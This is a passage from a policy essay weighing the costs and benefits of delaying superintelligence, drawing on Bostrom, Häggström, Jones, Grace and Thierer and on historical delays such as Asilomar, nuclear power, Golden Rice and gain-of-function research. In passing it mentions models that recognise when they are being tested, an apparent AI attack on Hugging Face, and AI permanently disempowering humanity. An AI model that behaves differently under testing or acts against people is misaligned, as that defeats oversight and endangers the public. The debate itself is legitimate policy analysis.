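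In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation doesn't reflect what people want. He expects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that most would think the question was mad. An advocate of speed could reply that they hadn't thought it through, but Häggström considers overruling them for that reason an especially dangerous kind of paternalism.

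The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world to continue, and perhaps for a society they can understand.

Bostrom has partial answers. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. As for understanding the world, he observes that most people already can't explain the devices and institutions they depend on, and that AI might help them. But no opposing preference cancels out a wish for humanity to continue, and Bostrom agreed that this wish belongs in the separate analysis he had put off.

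Some people think a life is complete at about 70, so that centuries more would add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and concedes that it would justify much longer waits. He rejects it because people's low opinion of old age may reflect illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that old people want to go on living, but the study asked about only one more year, so it is weak evidence that they would want 1,400.

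Death is also the worst outcome in Bostrom's model. If superintelligence could leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, the gamble looks worse than it does in his calculations.

#### Who agreed to the operation

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all, which he thinks shows "a shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't insist on unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

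Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by separating the question of whether an action would help from the question of who may take it. Somebody can work out whether an operation is likely to help without claiming the right to perform it. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means the paper can't show that a company may take the risk on everyone's behalf, even if superintelligence would lengthen the average person's life.

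An advocate of speed could add that people haven't consented to delay either. A woman with a fatal disease might gladly accept a 20% risk of extinction for a chance of a cure, and nobody asks her before imposing a pause. Bostrom expects such conflicts of interest, because people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He concludes that if society gives extra weight to people who are badly off, it should move faster than his main models suggest.

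Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. It would be wrong to test a promising but dangerous drug on a whole city because some residents are dying. A dying resident has a strong claim to try it herself, but it is much harder to see how her illness could entitle anyone to endanger her neighbours' children. For people who accept this distinction, the break-even figures count the deaths correctly but give too little weight to those caused by launching advanced AI.

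### The weight of future generations

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives. If those lives count, the case for waiting becomes far stronger. Suppose that 100 million people would be born each year for the next 1,000 years, and that each counts as much as a person alive today. Extinction would then mean losing about 108 billion lives instead of 8.3 billion, and a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.06 percentage points.

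Bostrom's own earlier work implies a far lower threshold. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million human lives. About 62 million people die worldwide each year. By that standard, a year's delay that led to that many deaths would be justified if it reduced the risk by an amount more than a million times smaller than the 0.75 points in the first calculation.

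Häggström is angry that Bostrom chose to publish the analysis that favours speed first. Politicians and AI executives may take its conclusion as advice, while Bostrom can answer any objection by saying he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. Bostrom told readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he doesn't necessarily think the person-affecting perspective is right. He described it as one part of a more complex view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several theories have votes. But the paper states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, which could be true only if future people don't count.

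Another critic in that discussion asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Since every generation has faced death, each would have had reason to gamble humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality, and people would probably have died out long ago. This is a good objection to ignoring future people completely. It works less well against someone who gives them some weight but thinks superintelligence offers a better chance of immortality than any elixir did.

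#### The reply that most people are not longtermists

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do today. One defender of Bostrom's paper replied that most people don't live by it. He said they have fewer children than their grandparents, keep burning cheap fossil fuel despite decades of climate warnings, and overwhelmingly focus their political debates on people now alive. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. If governments should act on what their citizens value, he argued, they should mainly consider the living.

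Bostrom agreed that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend much less on containing nuclear waste than on comforts for the present population, and they leave large debts to the next generation.

This evidence shows that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent. Bostrom's critic asked readers to imagine telling a politician that everyone had become infertile but would otherwise live out their lives happily. Practically any politician would call that a catastrophe, yet the infertility would hardly matter in a calculation that counts only the welfare of existing people. People may also neglect the distant future because they don't know how to help it, and preventing extinction is an unusually clear way to help.

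Many views fall between these positions. If someone values humanity's survival after their own generation as much as the lives of everyone now living, the break-even halves, from 0.75 points to 0.37. If they value it ten times as much, the break-even falls to about 0.07. Someone can therefore favour a year's delay without believing in trillions of future people, provided that the year makes AI noticeably safer.

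Concern for existing people is also not selfish. Someone can devote her life to curing diseases and still see no reason to create more happy people. She would have a sincere moral reason to worry about delay, and the critics who called Bostrom's perspective sociopathic were unfair to people like her.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones approaches the same choice through income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people become richer.

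An example with round numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises incomes by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that growth stops when the planner switches it off. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. The planner should keep going as long as the value of the growth exceeds the value of the lives at risk:

10% > 1% × v

So the planner stops when v reaches 10. Suppose that v is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday means less to them while their lives are worth more. How fast it rises makes an enormous difference:

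| When income doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Years before the planner stops | Income at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

If the extinction risk were 2% a year, the planner would never start in either case, because starting would be worthwhile only if v were below 5. A person who expects AI only to make people richer therefore has little reason to accept much danger, unless extra money remains remarkably valuable to people as they grow richer.

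Jones finds that the planner will tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Suppose 1% of people die each year, AI would halve this, and the planner discounts the future by 1% a year. The value of a life is then proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate, which gives 1 ÷ (1% + 1%) = 50 before AI and 1 ÷ (1% + 0.5%) = 67 after it. The planner would accept a one-off 25% risk of extinction for this gain, even if nobody became any richer.

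That result again depends on whose lives count. If the population stays the same size either way, with newborns replacing the dead, longer lives do not increase the number of people alive at any time. A planner who gives future people the same weight as present ones would see much less gain in longer lives, and would not accept a risk anywhere near 25% of ending all later generations.

Jones's planner cannot make AI safer by waiting, so the model is little help in judging a delay meant for safety research. Other models add that possibility. In a simple one that Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), the world faces a steady background risk until it has superintelligence, and the planner should launch when safety work no longer reduces the danger of launching faster than background risk accumulates. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argues that growth can make the world safer in the long run. People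 may currently be rich enough to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend much on preventing their use, and faster growth would shorten this dangerous period, even if it raised the risk for a while. His argument works only if people survive the faster growth, and supporters of delay doubt that they would in the case of AI.

More recent work considers options besides stopping and going ahead. Gan cites a 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo about a planner who doesn't know how information about a technology's dangers will arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee. Such a limit is closer to pacing than to a fixed-length pause.

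Under Gan's plan, customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, but he doesn't convert risk and services into a common unit, so his figures cannot show whether the plan's benefits outweigh that loss. In a second paper, Jones considers how much a society should spend to reduce the danger. If it values preventing one death at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. On that valuation, a government could justify a very large safety programme even if it rejected every proposal for delay, and the programme would not make anyone wait longer for a cure.

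## What earlier delays of other technologies achieved

Models of an AI delay depend on numbers nobody has measured, so both sides also argue from history. Critics of delay cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which they think governments held back out of fear, causing a terrible loss of life. Supporters cite the biologists who stopped their own experiments in 1974 and lost very little by doing so. In each case, it is fairly easy to find out who asked for restraint and how long it lasted, but much harder to establish what would have happened without it.

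### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might accidentally create a deadly germ, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In an open letter published in *Science* that July, they asked colleagues to suspend the research until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science.

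About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976.

The loss was small because the moratorium lasted only about seven months and hardly delayed commercial use. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

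No epidemic followed, but the research turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared, and the government relaxed its guidelines within a few years. The moratorium may therefore have prevented nothing, though it was a reasonable precaution because nobody knew in 1974 how safe the research was. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop when they are worried, but it does little to show that stopping made anyone safer.

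### Nuclear power

Critics often treat nuclear power as the clearest example of a technology that caution ruined. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* puts it first among the fields that have stagnated, ahead of drug discovery and high-speed transport, and blames regulation.

No government ordered a general pause on nuclear power. Local residents and environmental groups demanded stricter rules or an end to construction, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 won them much wider support. American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and after 1978 they ordered none for about three decades. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Stricter rules made construction slower and more expensive, while high interest rates and weak growth in electricity demand also discouraged building. France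 built most of its large reactor fleet in the same period.

The slowdown in reactor construction must have prevented some accidents, because fewer reactors were operating. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe. Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, and the American industry improved its training and equipment afterwards.

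Burning coal and gas in place of nuclear power has probably killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear plants prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, or about 47,000 a year. A single year of nuclear generation may therefore have saved as many lives as Chernobyl took by a high estimate. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates that closing German reactors caused roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year.

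Neither study measures what the world lost because of reactors it never built. If nuclear output had been 50% higher throughout and had replaced the same mix of fuels, it would have prevented about 900,000 more deaths by 2009. But nobody knows how much higher output would have been without the opposition. Critics have strong evidence that fossil fuels are deadlier than reactors, but weaker evidence for blaming campaigners for all the deaths that more reactors would have prevented.

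### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and weaken their resistance to infections such as measles. Researchers developed a prototype in 1999. Greenpeace and other opponents argued that cheaper remedies existed and that the rice was a ploy to win acceptance for other modified crops.

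The Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice and granted a permit for commercial growing in 2021. An appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 after 14 opponents, including Greenpeace, challenged it, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The court cited conflicting scientific views about the risks and barred commercial growing until the government submitted proof of safety. PhilRice, the public institute that helped develop the rice, appealed to the Supreme Court.

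#### The estimate for India

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated what the delay had already cost India:

1. Vitamin A deficiency cost the country about 2.3 million healthy years of life annually. This measure includes blindness and illness as well as early death.
2. On pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would have saved about 204,000 of those years annually, or 9% of the total.
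3. A ten-year delay from 2002 therefore cost about 2 million healthy years, or 1.4 million after discounting later benefits.

The calculation assumes that the rice could have been ready in 2002, which Stone and Glover (2016) dispute in *Disembedding grain*. According to Washington University in St. Louis (2016), where Stone worked, they found little evidence that activists had caused the delay, because the rice had not succeeded in test plots at Philippine breeding institutes. The Genetic Literacy Project, which argues for biotechnology, complained that opponents of modified crops had misreported Stone and Glover's article.

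In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied that the 2002 date came from the expectations of experienced rice breeders, and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators approve each insertion of new genes separately, at great expense. Breeders therefore crossed one version at a time into local varieties, although they would have had a better chance working with several in parallel. If this is right, regulation partly caused the poor results in the test plots.

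The loss for the decade depends heavily on how long regulation delayed the breeding. It falls by about half if the rice would have been ready in 2007 under lighter rules, and to zero if the rice would not have been ready until 2012.

Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how much harm the Indian government must have feared to make waiting worthwhile. They valued introducing the rice immediately at about $2.76 billion, minus the feared harm. They valued waiting at $1.07 billion, assuming that the evidence would take ten years on average to arrive and had a 50% chance of clearing the rice. A government would therefore wait if it put the feared harm above $1.7 billion, the difference between the two.

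This reasoning shows why a government might delay a technology it expects to be beneficial, if it could not undo any harm and expected to learn more. But the $1.7 billion was inferred from the delay, so if the rice wasn't ready, the figure isn't evidence of what officials feared.

#### How many people died

Estimates of the toll differ enormously, partly because they count different things. The writer Bjørn Lomborg cited eight million deaths from vitamin A deficiency over 12 years of delay, or about 670,000 a year. That figure counts everyone who died of the deficiency, including people the rice would not have saved. TRT World cites World Health Organization figures of up to 500,000 children going blind each year, half of whom die within 12 months. The Global Burden of Disease study estimated around 17,000 deaths from the deficiency in 2021. Some of the difference is because fewer children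 now lack the vitamin.

If Golden Rice had prevented 9% of these deaths, it would have saved about 60,000 people a year based on Lomborg's total and about 1,500 based on the 2021 total. These figures are rough because the 9% comes from an estimate for India that covers illness as well as death. Even 1,500 deaths would be a serious loss for each year the rice could have been in use.

The Philippines greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency without genetically modified crops. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that Golden Rice is unnecessary wherever affordable alternatives work, and they chose to study India because they expected the deficiency to last longer there.

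The delay's safety benefits are also hard to identify. Wesseler and Zilberman cite extensive reviews that found no harm to human health from genetically modified crops. Opponents of the crops would say that the extra testing was still worthwhile, and that many of their objections concerned farmers' dependence on corporations.

Golden Rice is unusual among modified crops because its main benefit is to poor children's health. In the European Union, where opposition has stopped farmers from growing many modified crops, the losses are mostly financial. Resource (2015), the magazine of Wageningen University, reported Wesseler's estimates that refusing one type of modified maize costs the EU more than €130 million a year, and refusing modified sugar beet another €100–160 million. He said that these refusals cause no deaths in Europe.

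### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous. In October 2014 the White House suspended federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Some scientists had campaigned for limits that summer, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, while others had opposed limits. The government lifted the suspension in December 2017, when it adopted a new process for reviewing proposals for such experiments.

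Researchers' estimates of the danger differ widely. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated that each year of such work on flu in one laboratory could cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average, combining a very small chance of an escape with the huge toll of a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who did some of the best-known flu experiments, calculated that work like his would start a pandemic less than once in a billion years.

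Stopping a single laboratory for three years would have saved at least 6,000 lives on average by the first estimate, and practically none by Fouchier's. The suspension also interrupted research that supporters of the work thought would help with vaccines and with spotting dangerous strains in animals, but there is no accepted estimate of how many lives this research would have saved. The suspension applied only to federal money, so laboratories with other funding could continue.

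### Whether temporary limits become permanent

Critics fear that a pause on AI would continue after the reasons for it had gone. In the Asterisk dialogue between effective altruists and the progress movement, one speaker observed that effective altruists, who worry more about what technology could do, tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while the progress movement sees it as fragile. This explains why the two camps view a pause differently, since a short one could do lasting damage if progress is fragile, but even a determined effort may gain only a decade or two if progress is nearly unstoppable.

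Earlier delays varied widely in length. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended on time, and the suspension of gain-of-function funding ended after three years. An earlier voluntary halt by leading flu researchers in 2012 was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. Golden Rice has faced obstacles for more than two decades, and American reactor construction never returned to its former pace.

One possible explanation is who asked for the limits. The biologists of 1974 wanted to resume their work, so they had reason to agree on rules that would let them. Opponents of nuclear power and modified crops mostly wanted the work to end. In this respect, the AI companies' employees who want a way to pace development resemble the biologists, and many supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence resemble the opponents of nuclear power.

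The conditions for ending a limit also matter. Berg's letter tied the moratorium to a conference that its organisers could schedule. The Philippine court demanded proof of safety, and opponents can always dispute whether the government has supplied enough. The 2025 statement against superintelligence is closer to the court's approach because it names no body to decide when its conditions have been met.

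Even strong opposition to one genetically modified crop does not necessarily stop the next. The Philippines has grown modified maize since 2002, and in April 2026 it approved a modified rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial growing, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops. The farmers' network MASIPAG asked for an immediate suspension, Davao Today reported in *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*.

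### Losses that nobody sees

An official who approves a harmful product may face an inquiry, while the people who die waiting for a useful one rarely know what would have saved them. Critics think this makes governments too cautious. The Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* describes how the problem can develop. After something terrible happens, a government creates an approval process to prevent a repeat, and the process works at first. Its main example is the boards that review medical research on people. It quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that they save "a tiny handful of people per year" while killing 10,000 to 100,000 by delaying better treatments. The estimate is rough, but the boards would do more harm than good even if the lower figure were several times too high.

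Wesseler and Zilberman add that doubts are most effective just before a decision. When officials expect to learn soon whether a fear is justified, waiting a little longer seems to do little harm. Opponents can therefore gain time by raising a new objection as approval approaches, whether or not the objection has merit. Supporters of an AI pause should worry about this, because almost any new test result could become a reason to extend the pause.

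The unseen losses from a delay are not always larger than the visible risks, and the accidents that a delay prevents are also unseen. For example, if the gain-of-function suspension prevented a pandemic, the people it saved do not know it.

### Grace's case that restraint is ordinary

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) responds to people who think that slowing a valuable technology would be futile and extreme by listing valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed drastically for safety or ethical reasons. They include nuclear energy, fracking, modified foods, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people.

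The last two are especially useful to her argument because countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though going ahead might make a country more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

Grace also thinks that commercial pressure is weaker than people assume, because small obstacles can hold up useful inventions for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay shows that progress is not automatic, but nobody chose it, so it is weaker evidence that people can slow a technology on purpose.

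Restraint can begin without a world treaty. Grace mentions the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped persuade colleagues to keep nuclear research out of journals where German scientists might read it. AI researchers could similarly agree on precautions, withhold dangerous results or move to other work.

Grace's list also supports the critics. It includes the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, when, by her figure, the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a vaccine, but the possible loss is enormous. Grace acknowledges that much of the caution she describes was probably excessive. Her examples show that societies can hold back a technology, but they don't settle whether doing so was wise.

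The list also suggests that people who want to restrain a technology don't always dislike it. Berg and his colleagues were among the leaders of the field they asked to stop.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Technology | Who had to hold back | Ease of hiding the work | Commercial pressure | Could people survive the feared accident and learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small research community | Fairly easy | Slight at first | Probably |
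| Nuclear power | Utilities and governments in many countries | Very hard for a power station | Strong when reactors were competitive | Yes, and they did |
| Golden Rice | A few public institutes | Hard once farmers plant it | Weak, since its developers offered it free for humanitarian use | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research | Laboratories with US federal funding | Easy | Weak | Probably, after a terrible pandemic |
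| Frontier AI | A few companies, and rival states if they are to match the delay | Hard for large training runs, easy for research on better methods | Enormous | Perhaps not |

Frontier AI is easier to restrain than most of these technologies in that so few companies can build it, but the commercial pressure is much greater. In 1974 hardly any company's income depended on recombinant DNA, and Berg mainly had to persuade fellow academics.

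An AI pause would also have to overcome three obstacles at once: the feared disaster has not happened, stopping would mean giving up very large profits, and rival countries would have to agree quickly. Recombinant DNA scientists stopped before any disaster, but little money was at stake. Nuclear power involved a lot of money, but opposition grew after accidents that everyone could understand. Grace might fairly answer that people once thought other kinds of restraint impossible too, but none of her examples clearly faced all three obstacles together.

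When judging the losses from delay, the most important question is whether people could survive the accident they feared. Engineers made reactors safer by studying accidents. Where people can learn this way, waiting for near certainty wastes lives, and the critics' examples are persuasive. If an AI disaster could permanently disempower humanity, nobody would be able to correct the mistake, and that could justify a much longer delay than the risk of a reactor accident would.

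Critics can reply that frightened people often think their own case is the exception. Some biologists in 1974 feared an uncontrollable epidemic, and they were wrong. Their mistake is a reason to carefully examine the evidence that AI could cause extinction, but it was a mistake about microbes and doesn't show that this evidence is bad.

### How people choose their examples

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has tried to collect such cases more systematically in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, and then pick a promising one to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how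 often attempts at restraint succeed, because it leaves out the attempts that failed.

Critics of delay select their examples too. They remember delays to technologies that look safe and valuable in hindsight, such as nuclear power, and have little reason to remember delays that stopped something harmful. Successful restraint is also hard for anyone to notice, because a technology that nobody developed leaves few records and no industry to object.

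A fair estimate of what delays achieve would need a list of technologies that people tried to delay, compiled without regard to how each attempt turned out. Recombinant DNA, nuclear power, Golden Rice and gain-of-function research are well known because people argue about them, so they can't supply that estimate, but they can still refute sweeping claims. For example, Asilomar disproves the claim that scientists will never voluntarily halt promising work.

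These four cases cannot show how often delays in general end within a few years. The main restriction ended that soon in two of them. Even if the four were a random sample of all past delays, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

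## What it means to oppose innovation

In 1974 Paul Berg asked biologists to suspend a kind of research that he did himself. Greenpeace opposed Golden Rice outright. Someone could say that both opposed innovation, but the phrase would mean something different each time. People who want to delay AI face the same ambiguous charge, which can have any of three meanings:

| What the critic means | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
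|---|---|---|
| They object to one technology on stated grounds | Their arguments and proposals | Demands that go far beyond what those grounds would justify |
| They want proof that no new technology could give | Technologies known to be safe and useful would have failed the same test | Some of those technologies would have passed |
| They dislike technological change as such | A record of opposing unrelated technologies, or of finding a new reason whenever an old one fails | Support for other technologies, and a change of mind when the danger recedes |

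Nearly everyone objects to some technology, so objecting to one is hardly a fault. Wanting to ban nerve gas does not make someone an opponent of chemistry. Yet critics often describe such objections more harshly. PJ Media's *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism* (2026) calls Bernie Sanders the "Luddite-in-Chief", although its author had reluctantly concluded that a slowdown or even a pause might be necessary.

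The insult doesn't fit the historical Luddites very well either. They were skilled English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. According to Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), they objected to a few business owners using the machines to take control of workers' livelihoods, but did not fear machinery itself. In *Why Read Digital Technology for Humans* (2026), Hanna defines his neo-Luddism as rejecting only technology that harms or oppresses ordinary people. Both accounts come from sympathisers. A movement with specific grievances can still be wrong, and cheap cloth eventually benefited many people.

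Dislike of technological change is the hardest version to establish, because it concerns what people feel. McGarry (2026), in *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses*, attributes to Amodei and other pessimists "an age-old propensity to see evil lurking in every major innovation". His evidence is that other people once worried needlessly about the printing press, the typewriter and machines that replaced workers. To show that Amodei sees evil in every major innovation, McGarry would need to find out what Amodei has said about innovations other than AI. John Maynard Keynes, one of McGarry's examples, was not a pessimist. He warned of "technological unemployment", but in the same essay he called it temporary and predicted that people would be several times richer within a century.

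McGarry also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists. More radiologists are working now than ever. Hinton expected too much of a technology too soon, which is a reason to doubt his forecasts but does not show whether he dislikes technology.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) uses the word "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a technology. An intense reaction can be correct, so the label doesn't establish that the fear is exaggerated.

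### Confidence that effects will be positive

The charge that supporters of delay demand impossible proof rests mainly on one sentence in the 2023 open letter. The letter said that powerful AI systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will ..." and their risks manageable. It also called for safety protocols that would make the systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

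Two weeks later, Bloomberg Opinion's editorial *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) called the demand for confidence "a formula for outright stagnation", arguing that nobody can ever be fully confident that a technology will have only positive effects. The editors didn't much mind a brief pause, which they thought would hardly slow AI and might draw attention to safety, but they feared that it would turn into "a more generalized opposition to progress".

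The editors described the demand as stricter than it was. The drafters asked for confidence, not full confidence, and since they mentioned manageable risks, they can't have expected only positive effects. On a milder reading, they wanted roughly what drug regulators want, which is good reason to believe that the benefits outweigh the harms. Penicillin passes that test even though it kills a few allergic patients. Regulators have approved thousands of other drugs on similar terms, so some technologies can meet the standard.

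This standard is much harder to apply to a technology with countless uses. A company can test a blood-pressure pill on the kind of patients who will take it, but nobody could have run a trial of the motor car. An engineer in 1900 could not have foreseen ambulances, suburbs or the more than a million people a year who would one day die in road accidents, so he could hardly have been confident that the benefits would outweigh the harms. The letter raised concerns about jobs and propaganda as well as loss of control, and the editors were right to the extent that nobody could be confident in advance about AI's effects on all of these.

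It would be wrong to call a demand opposition to innovation if it asked only for confidence that a system will not escape its developers' control. The car, the pill and the printing press would all have passed that test easily. If frontier AI fails it, the problem may be with AI rather than the test. Similarly, an inspector who refuses to approve a bridge because the engineer cannot show that it will stand is not demanding the impossible, since other bridges have passed.

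The editors' prediction of a wider opposition to progress doesn't fit what the letter's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, did next. In 2025 it moved from calling for a six-month pause to calling for an open-ended prohibition. That demand is much tougher, but it covers only superintelligence, a narrower target than every system more powerful than GPT-4.

### Innovation without permission

Critics see the precautionary principle behind demands to delay advanced AI. Its best-known statement, written at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, is that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". In this mild form, the principle means only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes a version limited to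 potentially catastrophic risks.

The strict form of the precautionary principle forbids a technology until its makers have proved it safe. Applied consistently, it contradicts itself, because delay can also do harm. If AI might cure diseases, nobody can prove that a pause is safe, so the principle would forbid both AI and the pause.

Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, argues for the opposite rule, which he calls permissionless innovation. Under this rule, people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and governments should generally deal with harms as they appear. He would keep much existing law, including lawsuits for damages, product recalls and consumer protection. Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Its *Stop the AI Pause*, which he wrote with Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole in 2023, recommends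 developing new rules as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise".

Thierer's main reason is that designers learn what is wrong with a product by using it. A ban on trials prevents some accidents, but it also prevents people from finding out how to avoid them. He adds that regulators who try to foresee every harm restrict products because of dangers that never appear, and miss the dangers that do. Their rules also tend to stay in place. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. Some of them presumably didn't need updating, but a rule about frontier AI could be obsolete within months.

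He quotes Wilbur Wright's advice that anyone who wants perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. Wright was courageous, but he is a poor model for AI policy because his experiments mainly endangered himself and his brother, and an argument for letting inventors risk their own lives does not automatically justify letting them risk other people's.

Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* describes work by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who object that permissionless innovation presents regulation as the enemy of innovation. Aviation supports their objection, since strict safety rules helped make flying something ordinary people would pay for.

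#### Thierer's exception

Thierer allows strict precaution for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test and some police profiling software may too.

What his rule permits depends on how the word "or" is read. If a harm needs only one or two of these features, AI that might permanently disempower humanity qualifies as irreversible and catastrophic, and the rule would permit a pause. If a harm needs nearly all of them, the harm must also be probable and immediate, and an unprecedented disaster might not meet that test until it was too late to prevent.

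The grammar favours the looser reading, but Thierer's insistence that critics must prove a risk favours the stricter one. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* also supports the stricter reading, summarising his view in 2025 as allowing experiments to proceed unless there is a "concrete, near-term threat". A supporter of delay could accept even this standard and argue that AI has posed such a threat since the attack on Hugging Face. Thierer could reply that the attack was far from catastrophic and that ordinary law can handle such cases.

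### When nobody can correct the mistake

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, quotes Bostrom's objection that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error".

Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose each new generation of a technology has a 2% chance of a serious accident. The chance of getting through 20 generations without one is

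0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

so there is a 33% chance of at least one accident. If the technology is an airliner, a crash would be terrible, but engineers would study the wreckage and make the next generation safer. If the accident permanently disempowers humanity, there is no next generation to improve. The same 2% is a reasonable price for learning in one case and an appalling gamble in the other.

Legal remedies fail in a similar way. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the fear of lawsuits gives it too little reason to avoid harm that large. Winter and Bullock also point out that competition pushes companies to hurry and spend too little on safety.

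Thierer first replies that, as Bostrom himself says, stopping technological development would require something close to ending invention everywhere, which Thierer thinks would be an existential catastrophe of its own. It probably would be, but hardly any campaigner proposes it, and a limit on frontier AI would leave most invention unaffected. His better reply is that blocking AI could deprive people of protection against other dangers, such as pandemics. Anyone who supports a long delay has to take that possible loss into account.

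A defender of trial and error could also point out that small disasters often come before large ones, so developers could learn from the small ones in time. Pacing relies partly on this hope, but models that can recognise a test make it less likely to hold.

#### What the past record can show

*Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026) cites history as reassurance that technology improves lives. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, argues that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. ITIF also said that current AI systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", a claim that the Hugging Face attack seven months later makes hard to defend.

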